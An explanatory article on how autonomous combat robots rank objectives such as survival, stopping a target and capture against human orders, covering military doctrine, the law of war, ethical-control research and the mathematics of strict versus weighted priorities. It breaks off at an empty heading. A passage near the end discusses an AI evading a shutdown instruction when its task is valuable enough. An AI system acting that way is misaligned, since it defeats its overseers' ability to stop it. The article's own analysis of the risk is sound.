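# Ranked mission priorities in autonomous combat robots and their conflicts with human orders

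## What a mission priority list is and who commands the robot

An autonomous combat robot is an armed machine that can choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. It usually has several objectives at once, such as staying intact, destroying a target, taking a prisoner or obeying a new command. When it cannot satisfy all of them, it applies its priority list, which ranks its objectives and limits. Engineers, commanders and military lawyers all contribute to that ranking, and an operator may try to change it during a mission.

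In this fictional case, an armed ground robot guards a river crossing at night while a platoon sleeps in a wood some way behind it. A man with a rifle comes down the far bank and starts to wade across. The robot's three objectives are to survive, to stop him, and to take him alive. Firing at once would very probably stop him and end any danger to the robot, but it would leave nobody to question. If the robot rolls forward and plays a recorded demand to drop the rifle, he may give up, or he may shoot out its cameras and walk past it. The operator, watching from the wood on a slightly delayed video feed, types a new order to hold fire because the man is wanted for questioning. The order may reach the robot before it shoots, after it shoots, or not at all.

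The story leaves open whether the man is an enemy soldier and whether the designers let the robot fire on people at all. It also leaves open what the platoon's commander put in the order for the night, and whether the operator's message outranks a self-protection rule.

### Weapon autonomy and the human in the loop

American discussion of these weapons mostly starts from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under its glossary, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can select and engage targets with no more input from an operator. The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists when it came out, used "human operator". The 2023 version still defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" makes little difference. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition. Outlook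 India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises the Red Cross's account of how such a system works. Sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or speed, and the system compares the readings with a target profile that somebody defined beforehand. At the crossing, the profile might be a walking figure with a long gun.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the American definition, its software may find and track possible targets, prioritize the selected ones and time the shot, but it may not select the targets to engage. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, while a model of tank does not. An operator who marks the man on a screen and lets the robot fire when it has a clear shot is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead tells the robot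 to stop any armed person at the crossing, the weapon is autonomous. Both weapons need some ranking of priorities, since even the semi-autonomous one may have to choose between taking a clear shot and staying under cover.

The Department also defines a subclass, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets by itself but is designed so that an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

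Soldiers and journalists more often speak of loops. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a person stops it, and with the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes between activation and attack. Outlook India cautions that these are not universally agreed legal categories, and that the real degree of control depends on the design, the deployment and whether an operator can act in time. For example, without any change to the crossing robot itself, its operator is on the loop when the radio link is faster than the robot's reaction and out of the loop when it is slower.

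According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision, the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the directive did not require a human in the loop. The phrase has since entered American targeting doctrine, in a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from that June. The revision calls present practice "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Initiating is a weaker act than approving, since a person who switches the crossing robot on at dusk initiates its actions without approving any particular shot.

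The definitions may change. In July 2026 a contributor to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, complained that writers routinely conflate the classes of weapon and that this can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had already ordered the directive updated within 90 days, but no revised text appears to have become public. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which reports that order, argues that the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon accepts that argument, a priority list running on a server far from the river would also be part of the weapon.

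### Orders, intent and weapons control

Armies had ways of telling subordinates what matters most long before they had robots. In US Army doctrine, a mission order states the result a subordinate must achieve and leaves the method largely to him. It comes with the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end, which guides subordinates once the plan no longer fits. For the crossing, the order might be to deny it to the enemy until dawn, and the intent might be to keep the enemy from finding out where the platoon is. A sentry who knew the intent would see that firing a shot would reveal the position, and so would letting a scout get home. He would therefore try hard to capture the scout quietly, though the order includes nothing about prisoners.

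Rules of engagement set out when, where and against whom soldiers may use force. Some countries treat them as guidance, others as binding commands. They permit and limit the use of force but do not normally prescribe how to achieve a result. They cannot make an unlawful act lawful, so they cannot authorise fire on an ambulance that is being used for medical work.

The weapons control status is the closest thing an infantry soldier has to a switch setting. A 2019 change to the U.S. Army's *Rifle and Carbine* (2016) describes it as a method of fire control that a leader sets based on the tactical situation, the rules of engagement and expected enemy contact.

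| Status | When the soldier may fire | The unidentified man at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only if someone engages him or orders him to engage | No shot unless the man attacks or an order comes |
| Weapons tight | Only at a target that he has positively identified as enemy | No shot while doubt remains |
| Weapons free | At any target that he has not positively identified as friendly | The status itself permits a shot |

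Uncertainty about a target prevents firing under weapons tight but not under weapons free. Weapons hold prohibits firing except in defence against an attack or on a live order, meaning a command that a human gives after the mission has begun. The manual was written for people with rifles, so it does not specify whether a bullet through a robot's camera counts as being engaged.

Leaders normally state the status in the operations order, in the warning order that precedes it, or in a fragmentary order, which amends an order already in force. A leader can revise the soldier's priorities with a single word by changing the status during the night.

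### What the law of war settles beforehand

Three principles of the law of war bind every commander, whatever the mission order contains.

Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Carrying a rifle does not prove that someone is a fighter, because farmers and police officers carry them too, and the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian. Weapons free is therefore subject to this rule. The one-line definition in the Army's manual presupposes that a soldier has already recognised a threat. A robot programmed with the definition but not that assumption would shoot at people it had not identified as threats.

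Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. It protects civilians near the target, such as a family in a boat behind the man. If the man himself is an enemy fighter, the rule does not require the attacker to weigh his life against the value of the crossing.

The law also forbids attacking anyone who clearly shows that he means to surrender, or who is too wounded or sick to defend himself, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. This protection applies even if the robot has no means of holding a prisoner. Parties to a conflict must also collect and care for the wounded. When the man in the river drops his rifle and raises his hands, "take him alive" is no longer a preference that the robot may trade against its other objectives, and killing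 him becomes a crime. The robot's sensors have to detect his surrender at night and within a moment or two.

### Where the ranking comes from

Instructions reach the robot from three sources: permanent design limits, the orders loaded for one mission, and live orders.

Engineers build in the design limits before the robot reaches a platoon, and nobody in the field can lift them. They might fit a mechanical stop that keeps the gun from turning towards the wood, or write a rule that blocks fire on a figure with raised hands. The Department of Defense wants systems that complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend, and that otherwise break it off or ask the operator for more input. The line between a design limit and a mission order is often blurred in this way, because the mechanism is part of the design but the time and area are set for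 each mission.

The commander and staff enter the mission orders before the robot leaves, setting the boundary, the hours, the target profiles and the weapons control status. After that, live orders come from whoever holds the control station. The American definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires only that the operator be able to intervene and terminate an engagement. A robot built to accept only that order could not carry out "Take him alive", which moves capture above destruction in its priorities and leaves it with a task to finish.

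People seldom write the resulting ranking down in one place. Suppose that the engineers have programmed the robot to return fire when something hits it. The commander sets it to weapons hold and notes in the statement of intent that a prisoner would be useful. The operator sends nothing. The man sees the robot and shoots at its cameras, and the robot fires back and kills him. In effect, the robot has ranked its own survival above his capture, though no one chose that ranking. The engineers wrote a defensive reflex, the commander assumed that weapons hold would restrain the robot, and no software processed the sentence about a prisoner. An investigator would have to name several people as commanding the robot at that moment, including some who knew nothing about the mission.

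### What the public record holds

No public record describes an armed robot in service that follows a single short priority list such as "protect yourself, destroy the target, capture". Outsiders know a little about what some weapons have done and much less about the rules that control them.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) recounts an attack near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, in which ten drones came down on a field and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI identified the targets inside an area that people had selected: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Taken literally, this describes a weapon limited only by the edge of that area, with no ranking inside it. The remark is weak evidence of what the software checked, because it comes from a manufacturer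 talking about his own trade.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India, which cites a *New York Times* investigation, human operators steered the drone towards the station and its software then picked the specific target, probably some propane tanks. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in the wreckage, with software that appeared to use visual recognition. This supports the claim that the software made the final choice, but it does not show which target it would have chosen if a lorry had stood beside the tanks.

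The drones in both cases appear to destroy themselves when they strike, so survival and capture were not among their objectives. There is less evidence about machines meant to return, although the demand for them is clear. An Army memorandum of 1 October 2026, which the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* summarises, directs faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets on its own.

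Much of the material that would show a ranking is not public, though not all of it is classified. The Pentagon has not released the targeting doctrine of April 2026, although it is unclassified, and NDTV reports that the newest edition available to the public is from 2018. NATO restricts its manual on rules of engagement to members and partner countries, while the San Remo handbook on the same subject is free to everyone. Readers can therefore easily study the general form of such rules, but usually not the rules for a particular operation. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent and noted that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

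### Two meanings of "protect the unit"

A platoon leader at the crossing might well tell the robot's operator to "protect the unit". A soldier means the platoon by "unit", but an engineer can take it to mean the single machine. The robot should fire when the man aims at its cameras if the engineer is right, but if the soldier is right, it has no reason to preserve itself for its own sake and should accept destruction if that gives the platoon time to wake up.

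The two readings differ morally. A soldier who kills to save the people beside him weighs one life against others, while a robot that kills to save itself weighs a life against equipment the army can replace. The robot's survival also protects the soldiers indirectly, since the crossing lies open once it is gone, but then its survival matters only as much as the people who depend on it at that moment. It matters a great deal while they sleep and hardly at all once they have moved on, so a fixed rank for "survive" in the list cannot reflect its changing importance.

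If the man is an enemy fighter who has not surrendered, the law allows an attack whether the robot is defending the soldiers or itself. The difference matters when nobody is sure who he is. Danger to sleeping soldiers can justify acting on imperfect evidence, but if only the robot is in danger, it can wait for better evidence, because the worst result is a wrecked robot. The Department of Defense's rules exempt both kinds of defence from senior review but list them separately: one exemption is for operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or vehicles with people in them, and the other is for those that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. Both exemptions cover only materiel targets, such as an incoming missile or drone, so neither covers a robot that shoots a man to save itself.

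## How a commander's priorities become machine instructions

The robot at the crossing cannot act on "Protect the unit" until someone decides which soldiers or machines the phrase covers, how near a threat may come, and what the robot may destroy or give up to stop the threat. Military staffs already write down many decisions of this kind, but for readers who can fill in what is missing.

### The lists that staffs already write

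Suppose the platoon belongs to a brigade whose staff plans the operation two days ahead. In US Army practice, intelligence, artillery and operations officers draw up a high-payoff target list for the commander to approve. It ranks the enemy units and equipment whose loss would most help the brigade's plan. If the enemy has to get vehicles across the river, bridging equipment may come first and mortars second. A lone scout with a rifle would not appear on the list, however dangerous he is to the platoon, because killing him would change little for the brigade.

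The same officers write target selection standards, which state how accurate and recent a report must be before anyone fires based on it. For example, a staff might require a report less than half an hour old that locates a mortar to within 150 metres.

Protection has its own list, taken from air and missile defence. Planners first rank everything worth defending by its importance, its vulnerability and the threat to it. The assets they have enough launchers to cover become the defended asset list. The joint force commander, who leads all the services in the operation, approves it. Such lists consist mostly of airfields, ports and headquarters, and a single ground robot at a ford would be very unlikely to appear on one. If it is left off, nobody above the platoon has decided what the robot is worth, so whoever writes its self-protection rule decides by default.

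The no-strike list contains hospitals, schools, places of worship and other objects that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect. The theatre commander's staff maintains the list and does not rank its entries. An object can lose its protection if the enemy starts to fight from it, but a person with the authority has to decide that it has. The joint force commander approves a separate restricted target list, which covers lawful targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions. For example, they may be allowed to disable a power station but not destroy it.

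These documents do not rank attack against protection. If the robot could destroy a bridging vehicle only by leaving the sleeping platoon unprotected, the target list would be a reason to go, and the defended asset list would be a reason to stay if the platoon were on it. An officer would ask the commander or guess what she wanted. Software needs either a strict order between the two aims or a weight for each.

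### What a machine-readable order has to add

By the time the brigade's plan reaches the platoon, it is only a few sentences in the order for the night. Converting those sentences into a file for the robot makes the text longer again.

| What the commander writes | What the robot's file must also contain |
|---|---|
| Deny the crossing until dawn | The corners of the area on a map, a clock time for dawn, and what the robot does when that time comes |
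| Stop armed men | A target profile and the confidence that the software needs in a match |
| Take a prisoner if possible | The movements that count as surrender, how long to wait after a challenge, and what to do if the man walks on |
| Protect the unit | Whose positions count, how near a threat may come, whether to fire or only to wake the platoon, and how much damage to itself the robot accepts |

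A commander never has to make most of these decisions for a human sentry. If no one answers the sentry's challenge, he improvises, but a robot needs a programmed response for that failure and every other one, including silence on the radio.

The confidence figure is easy to misread, though it looks like the most exact entry in the file. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a ground vehicle whose sensor reports 95% confidence that the object ahead is an enemy truck. The number describes how well the object fits the model that the software learned. A commander may be able to trust it in ordinary light and among familiar objects. But if the enemy has set up cardboard wheels to fool the sensor, or fog makes every vehicle look like a truck, the sensor can report the same 95% when no truck is there. A commander who sets the threshold at 90% has therefore not limited mistakes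 to one in ten. Under weapons tight, a soldier judged whether a target was "positively identified", but the file replaces that judgement with a number whose meaning is uncertain.

### Orders that people rehearse before machines run them

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in Monterey, California, have built small robot submarines since about 1990. From that work they developed a way of writing orders that both an officer and a machine can read. According to the school's project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, checking the orders beforehand should assure commanders that distant machines will carry out their instructions and "will not do what they are forbidden to do".

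In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) modelled a vehicle's control software on a submarine's crew. The lowest layer does the work of the sailors who operate the rudder and diving planes. The middle layer, like the watch officers, combines those actions into behaviours such as searching an area and keeps track of the surroundings. The top layer, like the captain, chooses each goal from a chart according to how the last one ended, and it handles no measurements. Their standard example is an unarmed mission.

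| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Go to goal 2 | Go to goal 3 |
| 2. Take an environmental sample in area A | Go to goal 3 | Go to goal 5 |
| 3. Search area B | Go to goal 4 | Go to goal 4 |
| 4. Meet a second vehicle in area C | Go to goal 5 | Go to goal 5 |
| 5. Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

The chart has no loops, so a mission can run through it in only eighteen ways, and a person can try them all. The tester plays the part of the vehicle. The program gives a goal, such as "Search Area A", the tester types whether the search succeeded, and the program gives the next goal. Once every run goes as intended, a senior mission specialist approves the orders in this readable form, and robot specialists generate the vehicle's version from them. The 2013 paper argues that the mission specialist can reasonably accept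 legal responsibility for errors in the orders because he has seen every path through the chart.

In this format, the planner sets priorities mostly through the branches. A vehicle that fails to get its sample goes straight home without searching area B or meeting its partner, as though the rest of the mission were worthless without the sample. The planner may have had a good reason, but nobody could infer that choice from the order of the five goals.

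In later work the researchers attached constraints to the goals. A constraint can be a permission, a restriction or a requirement that a human step in. In the sample mission, the vehicle must stay at least 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep, and it must always be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres. When the vehicle is about to break a constraint, the current goal ends and the vehicle follows a third branch, separate from those for success and failure. In one rehearsal the tester reported a constraint at every step. The program ended the search of area A, ordered the rendezvous, ended that too, ordered the vehicle home and then aborted the mission.

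Another program checks the chart before anyone loads it, and rejects the mission if the vehicle cannot detect that it is about to break a constraint. At the crossing, for example, if the order forbids firing on a man who is surrendering and the robot cannot recognise raised hands in the dark, the mission would fail the check while the planner could still send a different robot or change the orders.

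Every constraint must have a yes-or-no answer that a person, a simulation or the vehicle's sensors can supply. One example is "Is the vehicle outside the hazardous area?" The question "Would the harm to civilians be excessive?" can be used only if a person answers it. Brutzman and colleagues describe a robot submarine following an enemy submarine that illegally enters a protected marine reserve. The robot either abandons the mission or refers the decision to its commander, as the researchers would expect a human captain to do.

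Commanders also have a limited choice of goals. The command language of 2013 had twelve top-level goals, including attack, jam, patrol and search, but none for taking a prisoner. A commander who wanted the man in the river captured alive would have to wait for engineers to build and test that behaviour.

Rehearsal mainly tests the logic of the orders. The tester's answers are correct by definition, while a sensor in muddy water can report success when the search has failed. The lower layers are too complicated to test in every case, so the method sets a time limit on each behaviour and counts an overrun as a failure. The school's submarine Aries ran missions with success and failure branches in Monterey Bay, but its programs had no branch for constraints, and the evidence for that part comes from simulation. The researchers also chose an easy setting because, as they point out, there are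 few civilians underwater to harm by mistake.

Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) moved on to armed missions in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*. In one, unmanned craft overtake pirates who are attacking a merchant ship, warn them, and use lethal force if the fight escalates. In the hardest, an enemy makes a hospital ship seem to emit a warship's electronic signals. If a robot swarm reacts at once, it attacks a friendly or neutral ship, and the result is a war crime. The alternative orders prevent this automatic counterattack by requiring a person to confirm the ship's identity and authorise lethal force. Raytheon, a missile manufacturer, paid for the work and employed one of the three authors, and all three knew about the trick when they wrote the orders. The scenario is good evidence that such orders can include a compulsory human check, but weak evidence that an officer at sea would see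 through a deception he did not expect.

### Golden Horde

Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme, put preset priorities into real weapons. On 15 December 2020 an F-16 dropped two Small Diameter Bombs fitted with radios, processors and seekers for finding GPS jammers. Mission planners had loaded rules of engagement beforehand and a "playbook" of permitted group actions, each of which the software could use only under set conditions.

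According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the bombs established communication with each other and detected a jammer. Their software checked the jammer against the rules and determined that it was not the highest-priority target. The bombs then identified the two highest-priority targets but struck neither, because an improper software load prevented the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system. They hit a fail-safe location instead.

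The ranking had worked, so someone checking the list of priorities would have found nothing wrong. A rehearsal of the Monterey kind would also have missed the fault, because the tester would have typed that the bomb had turned towards its target. A branch for failure limited the damage by providing a harmless place to land.

An F-16 dropped four of the bombs in February 2021. In May, two F-16s dropped six, and a ground station sent those bombs a new target in flight. The laboratory reported success both times, but its announcements left out the target list and the rules, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the choices were. It described the weapons as semi-autonomous because they can use only approved plays and cannot break the rules of engagement. Under the American directive, that label fits only if the planners had selected the targets themselves, rather than loading types of target and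 leaving the bombs to select among them.

### Advance control directives

A bomb is destroyed on its mission, so the Golden Horde planners did not need to set a value on its survival. Somebody must set that value for a machine that should come back. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that the commander do so in an advance control directive, modeled on the advance care directives in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. The directive covers periods when a human cannot usefully intervene. The machine may be out of contact, acting too fast for anyone to follow, or acting so slowly that nobody can keep paying attention, as on a long undersea voyage.

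The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers and people who have run similar operations. They work through simulated missions, slowing the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones so that a person can think about each decision. The directive describes the machine and its weak points, the terrain and weather the plan assumes, the missions it authorises and the legal obligations that apply. It also records the commander's goals, values and tolerance for risk, divides responsibility between the commander and the manufacturer, and covers the recovery of a damaged machine and the records it must bring back.

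The same document should also cover risk to the robot. In Devitt's example, a small drone's pictures of a nearby enemy may be worth losing the drone, but a commander would be less likely to risk a person for them. The importance of the robot's survival can also change during the night. The commander at the crossing could write that the robot should stay, even if it will be destroyed, if that gives the platoon two more minutes to wake, and should withdraw once the platoon has left.

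Devitt accepts that cautious and bold commanders will set different limits for the same machine. If a new commander takes over while the robot is out of contact, it will keep running the risks that the previous commander chose. The directive also has to cover inaction. Devitt asks whether an unmanned vessel on a secret mission should give away its position to help stranded civilians. If the commander has not planned for that situation, the vessel will probably sail past them.

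Medicine gives reason for doubt. Devitt acknowledges that care directives have had some successes, for example with dementia patients, but that much evidence shows no link between them and the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways nobody discussed. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to functions a commander can plan for, and that it will not change its mind afterwards. The second point ensures only that the robot follows the directive, whereas the trouble in hospitals came largely from events that nobody had foreseen when writing one. Only the first point helps with that, by keeping the machine to simple jobs in predictable places. The idea remains a proposal. Each country would set its own legal requirements, and a directive would not replace the legal review of the weapon.

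### Whether intent can be written down

All these methods try to give a machine what the commander's intent gives a soldier. The US Army calls leading by intent and mission orders "mission command". In a paper published by the Association of the United States Army, the security scholar Robert Bunker objects that "mission command is solely focused on humans waging war", because its theorists never imagined armed robots. He writes that machines have no morals or emotions and don't understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice. He calls for a full review of how the doctrine would apply to them, centred on doubts about whether anyone could ever fully trust a machine with decisions that people used to make.

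There is also a case against extending mission command to machines that does not depend on honour. Intent is useful because a subordinate can notice when an order no longer serves its purpose, even in situations the commander never considered. Devitt wants to prepare machines for such situations, but also supplies some of the best evidence against extending mission command to them. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War of 1982, British forces came close to disaster while following a detailed plan in phases. Mission orders would have left them freer to adapt. A chart of goals with a branch for every outcome looks much like that plan, and may leave a machine just as little room to adapt.

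Some researchers respond that part of a commander's intent can be written into the machine's instructions. The Monterey researchers argue that ships and submarines have long worked far from their superiors under written orders and rules of engagement, and that a robot can usefully follow the same documents without anything like human judgement. Devitt expects orders for machines to be longer and more analytical than orders for people, with many more options and authorised paths, because a machine cannot interpret a short order.

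At the crossing, the commander's intent was to keep the enemy from finding out where the platoon was. The staff could turn that into two constraints, one against playing the recorded demand at full volume and one against firing unless the man comes within 100 metres of the wood. If he stopped in midstream, looked straight at the trees and started talking into a radio, a sentry would realize that the secret was already lost and that waking the platoon now mattered more than silence. The robot would stay quiet, because its file contains the constraints but not the reason for them. The staff could add a rule for radios, but it wouldn't cover other ways of signalling, such as a lamp.

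The reply therefore works for situations the planners foresaw, but Bunker's doubts remain reasonable for any others. Legally significant surprises are rare in deep water but common in a building full of people.

### A modelled assault on a building

Chinese military researchers have modelled robots in such a building. Reuters' *From dance floor to war*, published in September 2026, drew on more than 100 Chinese documents, including procurement notices, academic studies and patents. The documents show military institutions testing humanoid robots against battlefield requirements, trying to buy robots and the technology to train them, and studying how robots might work alongside troops. Reuters found no evidence that China has placed an armed humanoid with an operational unit, and reported that the machines still use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

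The most detailed scenario comes from an August 2025 paper by researchers at a test centre of the National University of Defense Technology in Xi'an. In it, six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, join two assault teams of soldiers to clear an enemy-held building floor by floor and room by room. The scenario uses equipment the researchers expected to be available within five to ten years. According to Reuters, they did not specify the robots' rules of engagement, their weapons, or what they would do on meeting civilians. The university did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

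Those omissions limit what the model can establish about a real assault, but they do not prove that China would send robots into a building without rules. An academic model can leave rules out for simplicity, and other documents may supply them. UNN's *China is preparing humanoid robots for combat operations*, a Ukrainian agency's summary of the Reuters findings, adds that the official newspaper *PLA Daily* has suggested that humanoids could move from support into primary combat and use weapons after a human confirms the target. Waiting for that confirmation in every doorway would slow the assault and leave the soldiers behind the robot exposed for longer, but skipping it would increase the risk to any family still in the building.

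## How software chooses between ranked objectives

Even with a complete file of orders, the robot's planning software must choose what to do at the crossing, because no single action does best on every objective. Suppose it is comparing three actions. The scores below are invented, and each is the chance, from 0 to 1, that an action achieves an objective. A capture also counts as stopping the man. He is an enemy fighter who has not surrendered, so the law permits all three actions.

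| Action | Survival | Stopping the man | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire from cover | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Advance and demand surrender | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the software compares actions on the top objective and turns to the next one only to break a tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because a dictionary sorts words in the same way, by the first letter that differs. If u₁(a) is the score of action a on the top objective, u₂(a) its score on the second, and so on, then:

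a beats b if uₖ(a) > uₖ(b) at the first objective k where their scores differ.

Objectives ranked below that first difference don't affect the choice. A planner can put three objectives in six orders, but at the crossing those orders produce only three behaviours. The robot withdraws if survival is ranked first, fires if stopping is first, and advances if capture is first. The order of the other two objectives makes no difference there.

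Strict rankings can work well when the top rule seldom applies. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a prototype for British roads that uses a ranking from the traffic rules, in which a police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. Most junctions have no officer or temporary sign, so the lower levels settle most questions. If survival ranks first, the lower objectives almost never affect the choice, because every action has a survival score and two actions almost never have exactly the same one.

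### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

S(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + w₃u₃(a)

The weights set how much of one objective the robot will trade for another. With a weight of 4 on survival and 1 on stopping, the robot gives up 0.01 of survival for any gain in stopping above 0.04. The next table varies the weight on survival and keeps the other two at 1.

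| Weight on survival | Withdraw | Fire | Advance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.85 | 2.10 | Advance |
| 4 | 3.96 | 4.70 | 4.20 | Fire |
| 30 | 29.70 | 29.40 | 22.40 | Withdraw |

The software chooses to advance when the weight is below 2, to fire when it is between 2 and 22.5, and to withdraw when it is above 22.5. An engineer who raised the weight from 4 to 20 would see no change in this situation and might conclude that the setting hardly matters.

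Even with equal weights, the robot's choice depends on how the engineer divides up the objectives. A capture earns credit twice in the table, once as a capture and once as a way of stopping the man. If the engineer redefines the second objective as stopping him by other means, advancing scores 0.20 on that objective instead of 0.80, and its total falls from 2.10 to 1.50. The robot then fires, even though the weights and the information about the man are the same.

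### Why no single score reproduces a strict ranking

No finite weight on survival will always give the same answer as a strict list with survival at the top. A weight of 30 did for these three actions, as would any weight above 22.5. But if a fourth action offered survival of 0.989 and a 0.90 chance of stopping the man, the weight would have to exceed 900 before the robot withdrew. If that action offered survival of 0.9899, the weight would have to exceed 9,000. The difference in survival can be arbitrarily small, so the required weight has no upper limit.

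Replacing the weighted sum with a more complex formula doesn't help, because no formula that gives each action a single score can reproduce the strict list, with survival first and stopping the man second. If one did, then at any given level of survival, an action certain to stop the man would score higher than one certain not to, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different survival levels could not overlap, because every action at a higher level would outscore every action at a lower one. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so each survival level would have a fraction of its own. But survival levels are probabilities, which can be any number between 0 and 1, and Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that there are more of these numbers than there are fractions.

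Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, approach the problem through expected utility theory, which sets out axioms for rational choice between gambles. The axiom that matters here is continuity. If p is better than q and q is better than r, continuity requires some gamble between p and r that is exactly as good as q:

αp + (1 − α)r ≈ q, for some probability α

Let p be the outcome in which the robot stops the man and survives, q the one in which it survives without stopping him, and r the one in which it is destroyed. Suppose these score 10, 0 and minus one million. A robot that maximises its average score will then try to stop the man whenever the risk of destruction is below about one in 100,000. A harsher penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero. If survival has strict priority, a gamble between p and r is worse than q at any risk of destruction,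 and better than q only when there is no risk. No gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q, so continuity fails.

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that a list of numbers, compared in strict order, can still represent the preferences of people who keep the other axioms but drop continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues extend his result to sequences of decisions, assuming that past events do not alter preferences about the future. They add an axiom called "Safety First", under which one outcome is so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking, and two numbers are then enough. The software first compares plans by their probability of avoiding that outcome. If two plans tie, it compares their expected reward when the outcome is avoided.

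Putting the robot's own survival in that top position therefore means treating the loss of the machine as infinitely bad, which an army that buys replacements does not believe. Strict priority suits some other objectives better. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that an instruction to shut down should have strict priority over a machine's task, because if the instruction had only a finite weight, a sufficiently valuable task would justify evading it.

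The impossibility matters less in practice because computers store a limited number of digits. If the software rounds every score to two decimal places, weights of 1,000,000, 1,000 and 1 reproduce a strict list of three objectives exactly. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single score may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment. They also caution that strict rankings suit only objectives that people cannot trade off, which may be uncommon. The theorem does rule out a single score that works in every situation, which is a reason to distrust weights that engineers tuned on a training ground and never checked in other terrain, such as at a river.

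### Slack and acceptable risk

Slack is the loss on a higher objective that a designer allows before lower objectives stop counting. The software finds the best available score on the top objective and keeps every action that comes close enough:

keep a if u₁(a) ≥ (best available u₁) − δ₁

Here δ₁ is the slack. The software then repeats the step on the remaining actions for each lower objective in order. With a slack of 0.05 on survival, it keeps every action that scores at least 0.94, so both withdrawing and firing remain. Firing is far better at stopping the man, so the robot fires. The order of the lower objectives makes no difference, because neither remaining action captures anyone.

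Because the software measures slack from the best action available, losing an option the robot would not have chosen can change what it does. Suppose its objectives, in order, are survival, capture and stopping, with a slack of 0.27 on survival. If the robot can retreat, the best survival score is 0.99 and the cut-off is 0.72. Advancing scores 0.70, so it is ruled out, and the robot shoots the man. If a fallen tree blocks the path behind the robot, the best score drops to 0.95 and the cut-off to 0.68. Advancing now passes, so the robot tries to take him alive.

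A fixed limit on risk avoids this. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each objective an acceptable level of risk, γ, and counts only the excess:

excess risk of a = max{ρ(a) − γ, 0}

In this formula, ρ(a) is the estimated risk of action a. All actions at or below the limit count as equally good on that objective, so the software chooses between them by the next objective. The robot's risk of destruction is 0.01 if it withdraws, 0.05 if it fires and 0.30 if it advances. With a limit of 0.05, withdrawing and firing both have an excess of zero, and the robot fires whether or not there is a tree across the path. If every action's risk exceeds the limit, the software goes back to choosing the least risky action.

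Engineers can also cap the average risk over many missions and maximise something else within that cap. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that the best plan under such a constraint may have to choose at random, whereas a strict ranking always has a best plan that does not. For example, a commander might require average survival of at least 0.80 and ask for as many prisoners as possible. The best policy would advance on just under two-thirds of nights, chosen at random, and withdraw on the rest, so two men who waded across in identical circumstances could be treated differently.

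### Rulebooks

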